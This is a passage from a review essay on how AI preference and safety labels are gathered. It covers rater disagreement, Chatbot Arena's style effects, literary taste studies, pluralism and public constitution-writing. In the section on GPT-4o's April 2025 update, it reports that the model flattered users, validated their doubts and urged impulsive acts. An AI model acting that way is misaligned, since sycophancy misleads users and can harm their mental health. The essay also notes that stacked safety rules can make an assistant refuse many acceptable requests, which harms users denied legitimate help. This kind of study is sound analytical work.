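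Raters also left 5,372 comments, some of which described problems that the study's categories (bias, sexual content and violence) didn't capture well. For example, distorted faces frightened people, although developers normally treat distortion as an image quality fault. Some raters judged the prompt as well as the picture, despite instructions to concentrate on the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

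Comments like these help identify missing rules, but they are a poor guide to how many people share a concern. A third of the 637 raters left no comments, while 90 left more than 20 each and together wrote at least a third of the total.

### Inferring each rater's safety rules

When raters disagree, a developer needs to know whether to retrain them, clarify the policy or reconsider whose values it reflects. Oesterling and colleagues try to determine this from the labels alone, without asking raters for explanations.

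The researchers start with a list of concepts that might matter for safety, such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject". An AI model records which concepts are present in each conversation. An algorithm then searches for a short set of rules that reproduces one rater's labels as closely as possible. A rule might be "unsafe if the user asks for advice and the model asks a follow-up question". A conversation counts as safe if none of the rules apply. The researchers fit rules to the experts' labels in the same way and look for rules that appear only in the rater's set.

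The method was first tested on AI annotators. When one annotator was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the inferred rules correctly showed the difference. The abstract reports accuracy above 80 per cent, but the results for five AI annotators on two datasets range from 71 to 83 per cent. The rules therefore describe an annotator's main habits but still get about a fifth to a quarter of the labels wrong.

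Applied to the human raters in DICES-350, the method found disagreements of several kinds:

- **Misapplied instructions.** Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The remedy is clearer instructions or more training.

- **An unclear policy.** Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics. The experts considered these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them. The remedy is to decide and add a rule.

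- **Different values.** A user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. No rewording of the policy would satisfy both groups.

The sorting into kinds is the researchers' own interpretation, because the inferred rules show which features go with a rater's "unsafe" labels but not why. Someone who flags conversations with abusive users may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't give such users a friendly reply. Objecting to a change of subject could equally reflect a rater's values, and Oesterling and colleagues accept that the boundary is often blurred. A developer could use the method to choose which few raters to interview and what to ask them, which is much cheaper than collecting reasons for every label.

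The results for human raters call for some caution. The paper's main text gives no accuracy figure for individual people, and with only 350 conversations, an algorithm can find rules that fit by coincidence. The data also covers all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work, so some of the apparent misreadings may be carelessness.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those inferred from the majority vote, so that the policy covers what any group considers harmful. But their models contain only rules that make a conversation unsafe, so adding a group can only make the policy stricter. If four groups each objected to a different 5 per cent of otherwise acceptable requests, the assistant would refuse 20 per cent of them. A minority that thinks the majority's rules are too strict would have no influence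 on the policy.

### The self-harm question under both paradigms

Suppose the developer's policy says: "Explain what research has found about self-harm, including how common it is and what helps. Do not name or rank methods, whatever the stated purpose." Response A lists the objects in order of frequency and cites the studies. Response B summarises the research, explains why it leaves out methods, and asks whether the user is all right.

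Under this policy, raters should choose B. A nurse might find A more useful, but she still chooses B because the label is meant to reflect the policy rather than her opinion. If a rater chooses A, the developer can point to the sentence in the policy that the rater missed. The next user who asks the same thing in different words should get the same kind of answer.

Now suppose she asks 200 people which response they would rather the assistant gave, and 45 per cent choose A. She learns that her rule is contested, which she might not have guessed from a team that all agreed with it. People who have self-harmed might also tell her that B's closing question sounds like an accusation, a problem her policy doesn't mention. She could then rewrite the question, add a rule about tone and ask clinicians whether the ban on naming methods is too broad.

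She still has to choose a threshold for refusing, such as half of people objecting or a tenth, because the survey results don't determine one. She also can't poll people about every new request, so the model has to generalise from the ones they rated. PluriHarms raters scored prompts rather than responses, so a high score for the self-harm question doesn't show whether people want a refusal, a general summary or a referral to a charity.

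Majority opinions can also contradict each other. Suppose three raters agree that the assistant should refuse only if a request seeks specific methods and has no credible academic purpose:

| Rater | Seeks methods? | No credible purpose? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for refusing, and a majority also votes against refusal. If a developer used these votes to explain why her assistant did not refuse, she would be giving reasons for refusing. She can avoid this by writing a rule in advance for whether the votes decide the facts or the verdict.

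### Whether a policy hides its authors' opinions

Critics of the prescriptive approach can argue that a written policy only disguises its writers' opinions in official language, and this is partly true. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already deliberated over the policy, and they treat its design as out of scope. Their method can train an assistant to apologise briefly and avoid judgmental language when it refuses a request, but it can't show that users are better off with such refusals.

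Raters' own judgments contain opinions too, and these are often harder to find. OpenAI's assistant learned to assume that users live in the United States because raters preferred the American hotline number, though nobody at OpenAI had written a rule saying so. In DICES, researchers had to model each rater to discover that some people object to follow-up questions. If a written policy banned such questions, a reader could find and dispute the rule, and the developer could delete it.

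This advantage depends on how the developer writes the policy and whether she publishes it. An instruction to choose the less harmful response hides almost as much as a majority vote does. Even a clear, public policy does not settle whether the developer had the right to decide for everyone else.

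## Taste labels

A user asks an assistant for a lentil soup recipe. Response A lists the ingredients and five short steps in 80 words. Response B, at 350 words, opens with a joke about lentils, explains why the cumin goes into the oil first, and says what to do if the soup is too thick. The developer needed a policy to choose between responses to the self-harm question, but she doesn't need one here because both recipes work and neither could hurt anyone.

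Raters are the authorities on which of two recipes people would like. A rater may click on the wrong recipe or have no real preference, but if they sincerely prefer one, no rule can show that they are mistaken. The same is true of most choices about length, formatting, tone, humour and creative writing.

A rule such as "be concise" is a poor substitute because it doesn't specify the reader. Recipe A is concise for someone who has made soup for years. A beginner who can't tell when lentils are done will find it incomplete, and B may be the shortest recipe he can follow.

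Suppose 70 of 100 experienced cooks prefer recipe A and 80 of 100 beginners prefer recipe B. B wins the combined vote by 110 to 90, so an assistant that always writes B gives 55 per cent of these people the recipe they prefer. If it wrote A for experienced cooks and B for beginners, 75 per cent would get the recipe they prefer. Personalised reward models are meant to capture this kind of gain, which a rule favouring either recipe would lose.

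But asking people what they like has its own problems, and some of the best evidence of them comes from public votes on chat models.

### Length, formatting and tone

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, vote between two answers before learning which models wrote them, as Contrary Research explains. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes.

In August 2024, the site's organisers estimated how much style affected the ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added four features to the formula: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. In simplified form,

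log-odds that A wins = score of A - score of B + 0.249 × length difference + 0.031 × list difference + ...

The length difference is divided by the total length of the two answers. For the soup recipes it is (350 - 80) / (350 + 80) ≈ 0.63 in favour of B, before the organisers' final normalisation. If that step divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56 per cent of votes between otherwise equal models. The coefficients for headers and bold text were only 0.024 and 0.019.

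These effects were large enough to rearrange the ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS calls length the dominant factor, although adjusting for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length did. Length and formatting are hard to separate, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

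They also point out that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it shows useful reasoning, in which case adjusting for length removes some of the quality along with the style.

It isn't obvious that anyone should remove style from a taste label. A visitor who chooses recipe B because it explains more has given a valid answer when asked which he likes. Adjusting for style makes sense for comparing the models on something else, such as accuracy. In effect, the organisers collected descriptive labels and then applied a rule about what should count. The style-controlled ranking is now the default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

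Tone also matters. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) used a language model to classify the tone of answers on the site. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. These win rates don't account for the answers' length or which models wrote them. In a formula that accounted for both, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and emojis made almost no difference.

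Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54 to 46. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants a joking insult rather than a kind reply. Annotators following a general rule about tone would have labelled these cases wrongly.

Developers can train a model to win such votes. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that LMArena later described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and added the publicly released version to the site. The customised version was one of the models that fell in the ranking when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and sentiment.

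### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance.

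OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI's "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make the problem worse in some cases.

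OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't conclude that the thumbs-up ratings alone caused the problem. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it probably shared the weakness of the new reward signal. OpenAI's model spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no specific test for it before launch.

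Users who rated flattering replies highly may have reported their feelings accurately. Suppose a man asks whether his wedding speech is ready. One reply calls it perfect, and the other advises him to cut the story about his brother's ex-girlfriend. He may like the first reply that evening but wish after the wedding that he had received the second. Both judgments are his own, so both are descriptive labels, but the first records immediate liking and the second records later approval.

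If 70 per cent of users prefer the flattering reply when they first read it, but 60 per cent would prefer the critical one a week later, a reward model trained on immediate ratings will learn to score flattery higher. Immediate and later judgements can also differ on small matters. For example, a recipe that is fun to read may be annoying to follow while cooking.

Later approval is harder to measure. Fewer people will answer a question about last week's reply, some will have forgotten it, and others will judge the advice by how the wedding went. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which changes the question that users answer. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, which enforces a written standard regardless of users' answers.

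### Expert and lay readers

With fiction, the developer also has to decide whose preferences she wants. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing with those of 516 college-educated general readers. The readers saw pairs of excerpts, each up to 450 words long, in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. One of the 28 writers had written one excerpt and an AI model the other, but the readers weren't told which was which. The model had either been prompted with instructions and examples or been fine-tuned (trained further) on the author's complete works.

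| Readers | Preferred prompted AI | Agreement (kappa) | Preferred fine-tuned AI | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | About 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers | About 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |

These figures are for overall writing quality, and those for prompted AI are calculated from the published odds ratios. The two groups had opposite preferences about the prompted text. Both favoured the fine-tuned text, but the general readers did so by a wider margin.

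The trained writers agreed moderately with one another, but the general readers hardly agreed. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this because general readers have diverse tastes. But non-attitudes would produce the same result. If every general reader had picked the AI excerpt at random 57 per cent of the time, kappa would have been about zero. A retest would help separate the two explanations.

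The groups also gave different reasons. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes an experiment with the same design and 131 lay judges. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a text was easy to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division across several datasets. Its mostly lay group favoured readable texts with rich sentence structure, and its mostly expert group gave more weight to themes and varied style.

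Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them when they had preferred AI text. Many lost confidence in their taste, and some began to question their criteria for good writing. Their original choices still show what they liked when they didn't know the source. But if a reader would withdraw a preference after learning who wrote the text, that is another label, which separates immediate liking from later approval.

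Neither group of readers is wrong. A developer who recruits annotators from the general public will train her assistant towards clear, easy-to-follow prose, which may be enough for her. If she wants to please literary editors, she will need more than one annotator like them, because even the trained writers often disagreed.

### How well models and rubrics predict taste

Reward models can predict readers' taste to some extent, especially when trained on those readers' preferences. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used preferences between stories on Reddit as labels. The best general-purpose AI grader agreed with the human preference 73 per cent of the time, while reward models trained on 43,827 pairs of stories reached 78 per cent.

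*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study from ByteDance and its collaborators, reports much weaker results on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers filtered out texts with errors and pairs with large differences in length. Four standard reward models chose the preferred text only 52.7 per cent of the time, and AI graders did so 53.9 per cent. The researchers conclude that current training mostly teaches models to detect errors.

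The abstract contrasts this with 81.8 per cent for reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring. But that was the best model's result in English, and the three models of this kind averaged about 65 per cent across both languages. The 52.7 per cent is also uncertain, because two of the four standard models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which may be a copying error.

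The labels also differ from Reddit readers' preferences. Eleven annotators spent eight hours learning a four-point scale whose top score required "genuine creativity, stylistic flair, and deep engagement". The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of its three annotators favoured the same text. These are prescriptive labels about taste, so a reward model could do badly on them and still predict what ordinary readers enjoy.

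In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's taste written criteria can capture. They gathered 317 million existing judgments, such as upvotes, prizes and editors' selections, on 2.8 million texts. Algorithms searched the data for criteria that predicted the judgments, and an AI grader scored each text on those criteria. The researchers compared a model trained only on these scores with one trained on both the scores and the texts.

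For upvotes on Reddit stories, a model using 144 criteria reached an AUROC of 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing. The model trained on the full texts reached 0.79. The share of predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore

(0.665 - 0.5) / (0.79 - 0.5) ≈ 0.57

which matches the 57 per cent that Spangher and colleagues report for stories rated by crowds. Some of the full model's advantage came from clues unrelated to quality, and the researchers estimate that it would fall to 0.73 without them. If the criteria's score stayed at 0.665, their share would then be 72 per cent. The search for more criteria had almost stopped producing gains, so a longer rubric probably wouldn't close the rest of the gap.

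Other kinds of taste were easier to put into words. Criteria captured about 85 per cent of the predictable preference for jokes on Reddit. The full model predicted experts' best-of lists of fiction no better than the criteria did, though neither necessarily predicted them well. Spangher and colleagues suggest that rubrics are probably sufficient where the gap between the full model and the criteria is small, but may leave out part of what people value where it is large.

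The two models also ranked 7,236 AI-written stories differently. The criteria-based model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Since the full model was trained on crowd votes, ordinary readers may respond to voice more than their stated reasons suggest.

A rubric also depends on the AI grader that applies it. *R2-Write* (2026), a paper on training models to write, reports that graders matched human judgment in 89 per cent of 50 creative-writing cases, though the method's own developers ran the check. By contrast, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.01) between AI and human ratings of how surprising human-written stories were. A grader can often check whether a story meets a prompt's requirements, but whether the story surprises a reader depends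 on what that reader expected.

### The answers raters never see

Raters who vote can only compare the responses they are shown. If the assistant always writes chatty recipes of about 350 words, raters can choose the best of them, but the developer won't find out that 45 per cent of her users would prefer 80 words.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows how narrow the choice of answers can be, though it concerns values rather than literary taste. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday prompts such as requests for writing help or travel recommendations. People chose among four answers, which the researchers had selected to include opposing values, such as secular and traditional ones, or personal freedom and security.

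Participants' choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers were almost all secular and focused on self-expression. Only 41 per cent of the human participants had preference scores within the models' range.

Preference projects usually show raters two to four answers sampled independently from one or more models. In the researchers' tests, a set of four included a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time and a security-minded one 30 per cent of the time. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably raise these figures, but asking one model to write four answers together that represented "diverse values" raised them to 60 and 53 per cent. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

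They then tested whether training could teach a model to favour a particular value. They had an AI grader choose the answer to each PRISM prompt that was closest to that value, then trained the model on its choices. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers, even answers from 21 different models, beat the original only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the same grader chose the training labels and judged the results, the test shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but it doesn't show whether people were happier with the resulting models.

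The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can study how opinions differ on the same set of answers, which is difficult with PRISM. The raters also explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons.

A developer could apply the idea to taste by asking for four soup recipes that differ in length, format and tone. She would still have to think of the right differences, because if none of the recipes had a photograph or a shopping list, she wouldn't learn that people wanted one.

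### The soup recipes under a style sheet

Now suppose the developer works for a publisher whose style sheet limits recipes to 100 words, requires numbered steps, and bans jokes and introductions. Under this standard, every rater should choose recipe A, including beginners who would rather cook from B.

Answers to "Which do you like?" can train a reward model to predict how much the sampled people will enjoy a recipe. If the developer also records who answered and how much they cook, she can train a model that recommends A to some people and B to others. Style-sheet labels can instead train an assistant to write consistently in the publisher's style, or a checker to catch recipes that break it, but they don't measure whether anyone enjoys the recipes.

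A house style is a good reason for prescribing taste. A publisher may want hundreds of recipes to read like parts of the same book, even if many readers would prefer a particular recipe with a joke. Voting on recipes one at a time would give the publisher a mixture of styles.

Accessibility is a stronger reason to set a rule, because a majority vote can harm the people the rule protects. Most sighted raters might like a recipe laid out as a table with decorative symbols. A blind cook using a screen reader might find it exhausting to listen to, but would be outvoted. The developer should ask blind users what works for them and require it, even if most raters prefer something else.

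A written standard also works well when a product has one audience. An app for professional kitchens can leave out the advice about thick soup because its users already know what to do. The instruction "Be concise" is much clearer there because annotators know who the answers are for.

A general assistant has no such audience. OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality can't suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in 2025, and said it was working on letting users choose from several. The assistant still needs a way to answer new users before it has any information about them. A developer can write a standard for that first answer and let the user's preferences replace it, except where safety or honesty is at stake.

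A high score under a style sheet shows that a text follows the sheet, but it is easily mistaken for evidence of better writing. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three Korean literature students marked essays on a 100-point scale, and the AI essays received higher totals than the essays written by students. The paper warns that the totals reflect what the scale rewards and don't make the AI essays stronger in every respect. Likewise, every rater could give the publisher's recipe A perfect marks even if it doesn't tell beginners how long to boil the lentils.

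## Who should set the standard: the arguments for control and for pluralism

A user asks an assistant whether the voting age should fall to 16. Response A argues that it should. Response B sets out the main arguments on each side and leaves the conclusion to the user. A developer could write a rule for choosing between them, or ask the public which response the assistant should give. Either method would produce usable labels, but people disagree about who is entitled to make a choice that affects millions of users.

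### The case for control

A written rule lets the developer treat every user alike. If her assistant gave most people response B but argued for letting 16-year-olds vote whenever a small panel of raters had leaned that way, users could fairly suspect it of bias.

Control also gives the public someone to hold responsible. Unlike anonymous raters, a company can pay damages or withdraw a product. Coyne argues that developers keep all the responsibility when raters only apply the developers' judgment. If raters contribute their own judgments, developers gain a reason not to interfere, and responsibility becomes more dispersed, so that at worst nobody answers for the harm an assistant does.

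Outsiders can also read and dispute a published standard. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* argues that publication lets people request specific changes, tell whether a strange response was intended, and check whether the company met its own standard. These benefits remain even if the standard is bad. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that the public can debate written constitutions more easily than "opaque choices by crowdworkers".

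The best reply is that people can dispute a rule without having any power over it. A reader who objects to response B can complain, and the company can ignore her. She may not even know whether the model follows the rule she is disputing. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing constitutions for AI models, pointed out that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it. A defender of control can answer that this calls for better testing, and that testing needs a written rule to test against. That seems right, but better testing wouldn't give the reader any more power over the rule.

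### The case for pluralism

Few people write these rules, and they are often alike. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models often skew towards male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. Kirk and colleagues argue that when developers turn a vague goal such as alignment into data, the question of which values to use becomes a question of whose values to use. If many organisations rely on the same few models, what one team overlooks can affect people everywhere.

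Majority views can also drown out minority views. Coyne calls this majoritarian collapse and suggests that it can happen when developers who mean to represent the public remove outlying raters or average out their answers.

Finally, the people affected by an assistant may know about harms that its developers miss. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. He argues that a developer needs a diverse group of raters to find such harms, and that this group may not be representative. If one person in 200 uses a screen reader, a representative sample of 1,000 people will contain about five of them. A developer who wants to know how her assistant fails blind users should recruit many more.

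Defenders of control can reasonably reply to much of this that a developer can learn about harms by consulting the people affected, then write the rule herself. Concern for minorities is also a reason against a public vote, since a developer can protect screen-reader users even when most voters wouldn't think of them.

The argument about who writes the rules is harder to answer, because even a developer who gets good advice chooses which of it to follow. She could respond that someone must always choose whom to ask and how to count the answers. But choosing a procedure before seeing the results gives her less power than choosing the outcome afterwards.

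### Coyne's three roles for raters

Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose response A, which argues for letting 16-year-olds vote, but the developer prefers response B. Coyne distinguishes three roles the raters might have, and what the developer should do next depends on which role she gave them.

In the extension role, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases she has no time to judge herself. If she is sure that she wanted B, the 70 raters who chose otherwise made a mistake, and she has no reason to defer to them.

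When raters serve as evidence, their answers give her reasons to change her beliefs. These may be beliefs about a fact, such as whether a response states the current voting age correctly, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find response B evasive. She should take the 70 answers seriously, but she can still choose B if other evidence outweighs them.

When raters act as an authority, their choice gives a person a reason to act even if she still thinks they are wrong. The reason comes from who the raters are, just as a legislature's vote counts because its members represent the public. Coyne describes such a panel as a "mini-legislature".

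Each role has different consequences for the design of a project:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' labels, or measure agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement | A single verdict is usually enough |
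| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both agreement and designers' labels | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both agreement and designers' labels | Depends on what is fair |

Agreement is a useful check only when all the raters are aiming at one target.

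Coyne suggests majority rule as a starting point for the authority role. Majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win another. If the same 60 per cent won every vote about the assistant, the other 40 per cent would have much less reason to accept the results.

The extension role corresponds closely to the prescriptive paradigm. Descriptive labels can serve as evidence about a community's views or as an exercise of authority, and the same labels could serve either purpose. The developer may weigh a 70-30 survey result against other considerations, but she should normally follow a 70-30 vote by a panel with authority. Expert evidence doesn't fit either paradigm neatly. A pharmacist who checks a dosage gives her own judgment, but if two pharmacists disagree, at least one is probably wrong.

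### Combining the roles

Coyne argues that nobody can consistently combine extension with authority. Suppose the developer announces that a public panel will decide how her assistant discusses voting. She recruits only people who agree with her on test questions, trains them with examples she has labelled, and removes anyone who starts to disagree. The panel will probably choose response B, as she would. But its authority was supposed to come from representing the public independently of her wishes, and each of these steps makes it less independent.

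Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because following the designers' opinion is different from seeking the truth. They don't conflict when the designers themselves prefer to follow the facts or the community's views. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

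Coyne names three failures that result from mixing the roles carelessly.

Self-defeat occurs when parts of a project work against each other. One of Coyne's examples is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, which selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers but also asked them how well they could identify speech that is sensitive for different groups. Coyne thinks the second criterion belongs to the evidence role and doesn't fit the first. But researchers who want to catch such speech have good reason to hire people who recognise it, so this looks like the exception he allows. His other example is more persuasive. Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves, but discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel, which diluted their independent judgments.

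Fragmentation occurs when unclear instructions leave raters to choose their own roles. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left unclear whether they should apply company policy, their own values or their community's standards. Coyne suggests this ambiguity may partly explain why raters so often disagree. He doesn't test the idea, but it fits the low agreement that Röttger and colleagues found among raters given only a one-sentence definition of hate speech.

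Misattribution occurs when a company misdescribes a process, for example by saying that the public decided something the company decided itself. If the assistant then causes harm, the raters appear to share the blame, although the company kept the power. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". It may be the most serious of the three failures, because the public gains no real say and loses the clear responsibility that comes with control.

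### Whether a sample of the public can hold authority

Coyne doesn't think a single rater has any authority over an assistant. He argues that a group can have some if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company consents to its authority. He anticipates the objection that the company designs the whole process, and replies that governments create independent agencies that sometimes supervise the government itself. A company could likewise choose the question and the method of counting, then not interfere with the result.

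This argument can still hold when the company chooses the question. A jury in an American criminal trial doesn't choose the charge, but the judge can't overrule its acquittal. The company's choice of options can matter more, because if every response it shows the panel declines to discuss the voting age, the panel can't choose one that discusses it. The panel's vote would mean more if its members could reject all the options or add their own.

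The company's power to discard the panel's answer is a bigger problem. A government often has to change or break a law to ignore an independent agency, but a company that ignores its panel may face no consequences unless it has made a public commitment. Coyne admits that companies seldom consent explicitly, but says that outsiders can infer consent from how a company sets up the raters' role and words its instructions. A company could easily deny that it had consented in this way if it disliked the panel's answer.

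The company's consent also doesn't give users who disagree with the panel a reason to accept the panel's decision. Random selection is meant to provide one, but people who sign up for paid online surveys are not a random sample of the public, and they may not know they are acting on anyone's behalf.

Coyne's claim therefore seems right only when the company has limited its discretion in advance. It could do this by publishing the question, the counting rule and the kinds of result it will accept, and by promising to explain any departure from them. Otherwise, even a representative panel only provides evidence for the company to weigh. Coyne cites jury learning as an example of the authority role, but it does poorly on this test because the developer chooses the jury's composition and a model predicts the jurors' votes.

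### Three kinds of pluralism and the labels they need

A panel with real authority would still have to decide how an assistant should serve people who disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, and each would need different labels.

**Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They also allow extra restrictions for safety.

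Ordinary preference labels don't show which answers people find reasonable, because someone who favours votes at 16 may also find the case against them reasonable. The researchers suggest collecting people's answers, grouping similar ones, and then polling people on which are reasonable. The developer also has to decide what share of people must find an answer reasonable for it to be included. If 12 per cent think it reasonable to let children of any age vote, a threshold of 10 per cent would include that view, but one of 15 per cent would exclude it. Too low a threshold risks making a fringe view look as well supported as the others, so the researchers suggest stating how much support each answer has.

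**Steerable pluralism** means that the assistant can faithfully adopt a perspective on request, such as a conservative view of the voting age. The labels should record whether a response reflects that perspective. Ideally, they should come from people who hold it, since others may not notice a caricature. The developer still decides which perspectives the assistant may adopt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation, which requires labels linked to individual users, as steerable pluralism.

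**Distributional pluralism** means that the assistant gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 35 per cent of that population favour voting at 16, the assistant favours it in 35 per cent of its answers. This requires a representative sample of people's own answers, not combined by majority vote. It is useful for simulating a survey, but a person who asks the assistant for advice would in effect get a randomly chosen opinion.

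Sorensen and colleagues found initial evidence that the usual training to follow instructions and preferences reduces distributional pluralism. They compared models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans, using a distance that is zero when two distributions match. After this training, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for one version of Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Llama 2. These models are now old, and multiple-choice answers may not reflect how models discuss a subject at length. A developer who wants consistent answers might welcome the change.

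Overton pluralism may be easier to combine with current methods. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another model to summarise their answers.

Sometimes the assistant can give only one response, and the developer has to combine people's judgments. Sorensen and colleagues include a formula that shows what she is choosing:

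welfare = (average of u^(1 - α))^(1 / (1 - α))

Here u is how much each person values a response, and α is a number other than 1 that sets how much extra weight goes to those who value it least. (A separate formula covers α = 1.) Suppose three people value response A at 9, 9 and 1, and response B at 6, 6 and 5. With α at 0, welfare is the ordinary average, so A scores higher, 6.3 to 5.7. With α at 2, B scores higher, 5.6 to 2.5. As α grows without limit, only the least satisfied person counts, and B scores higher, 5 to 1. The labels can supply the values of u if one person's 9 means the same as another's, but they don't determine which α the developer should use.

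### Letting the public write a constitution

Control and pluralism can be combined if the public helps write a standard and the developer then applies it uniformly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment, first announced in 2023, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had never heard of generative AI.

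Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all those available, before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained.

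Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. To find statements that both groups supported, the researchers used

consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

Suppose one group contains 65 per cent of participants and the other 35 per cent. If 86 per cent of each group supports a statement, its consensus score is about 0.74. A second statement, supported by 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller, scores about 0.67, although its overall support is also 86 per cent. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

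This gives the smaller group more protection than the "rule by the majority" that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes. But it protects only groups that can be identified from voting patterns. For example, five screen-reader users spread across both groups couldn't block a statement that harmed them.

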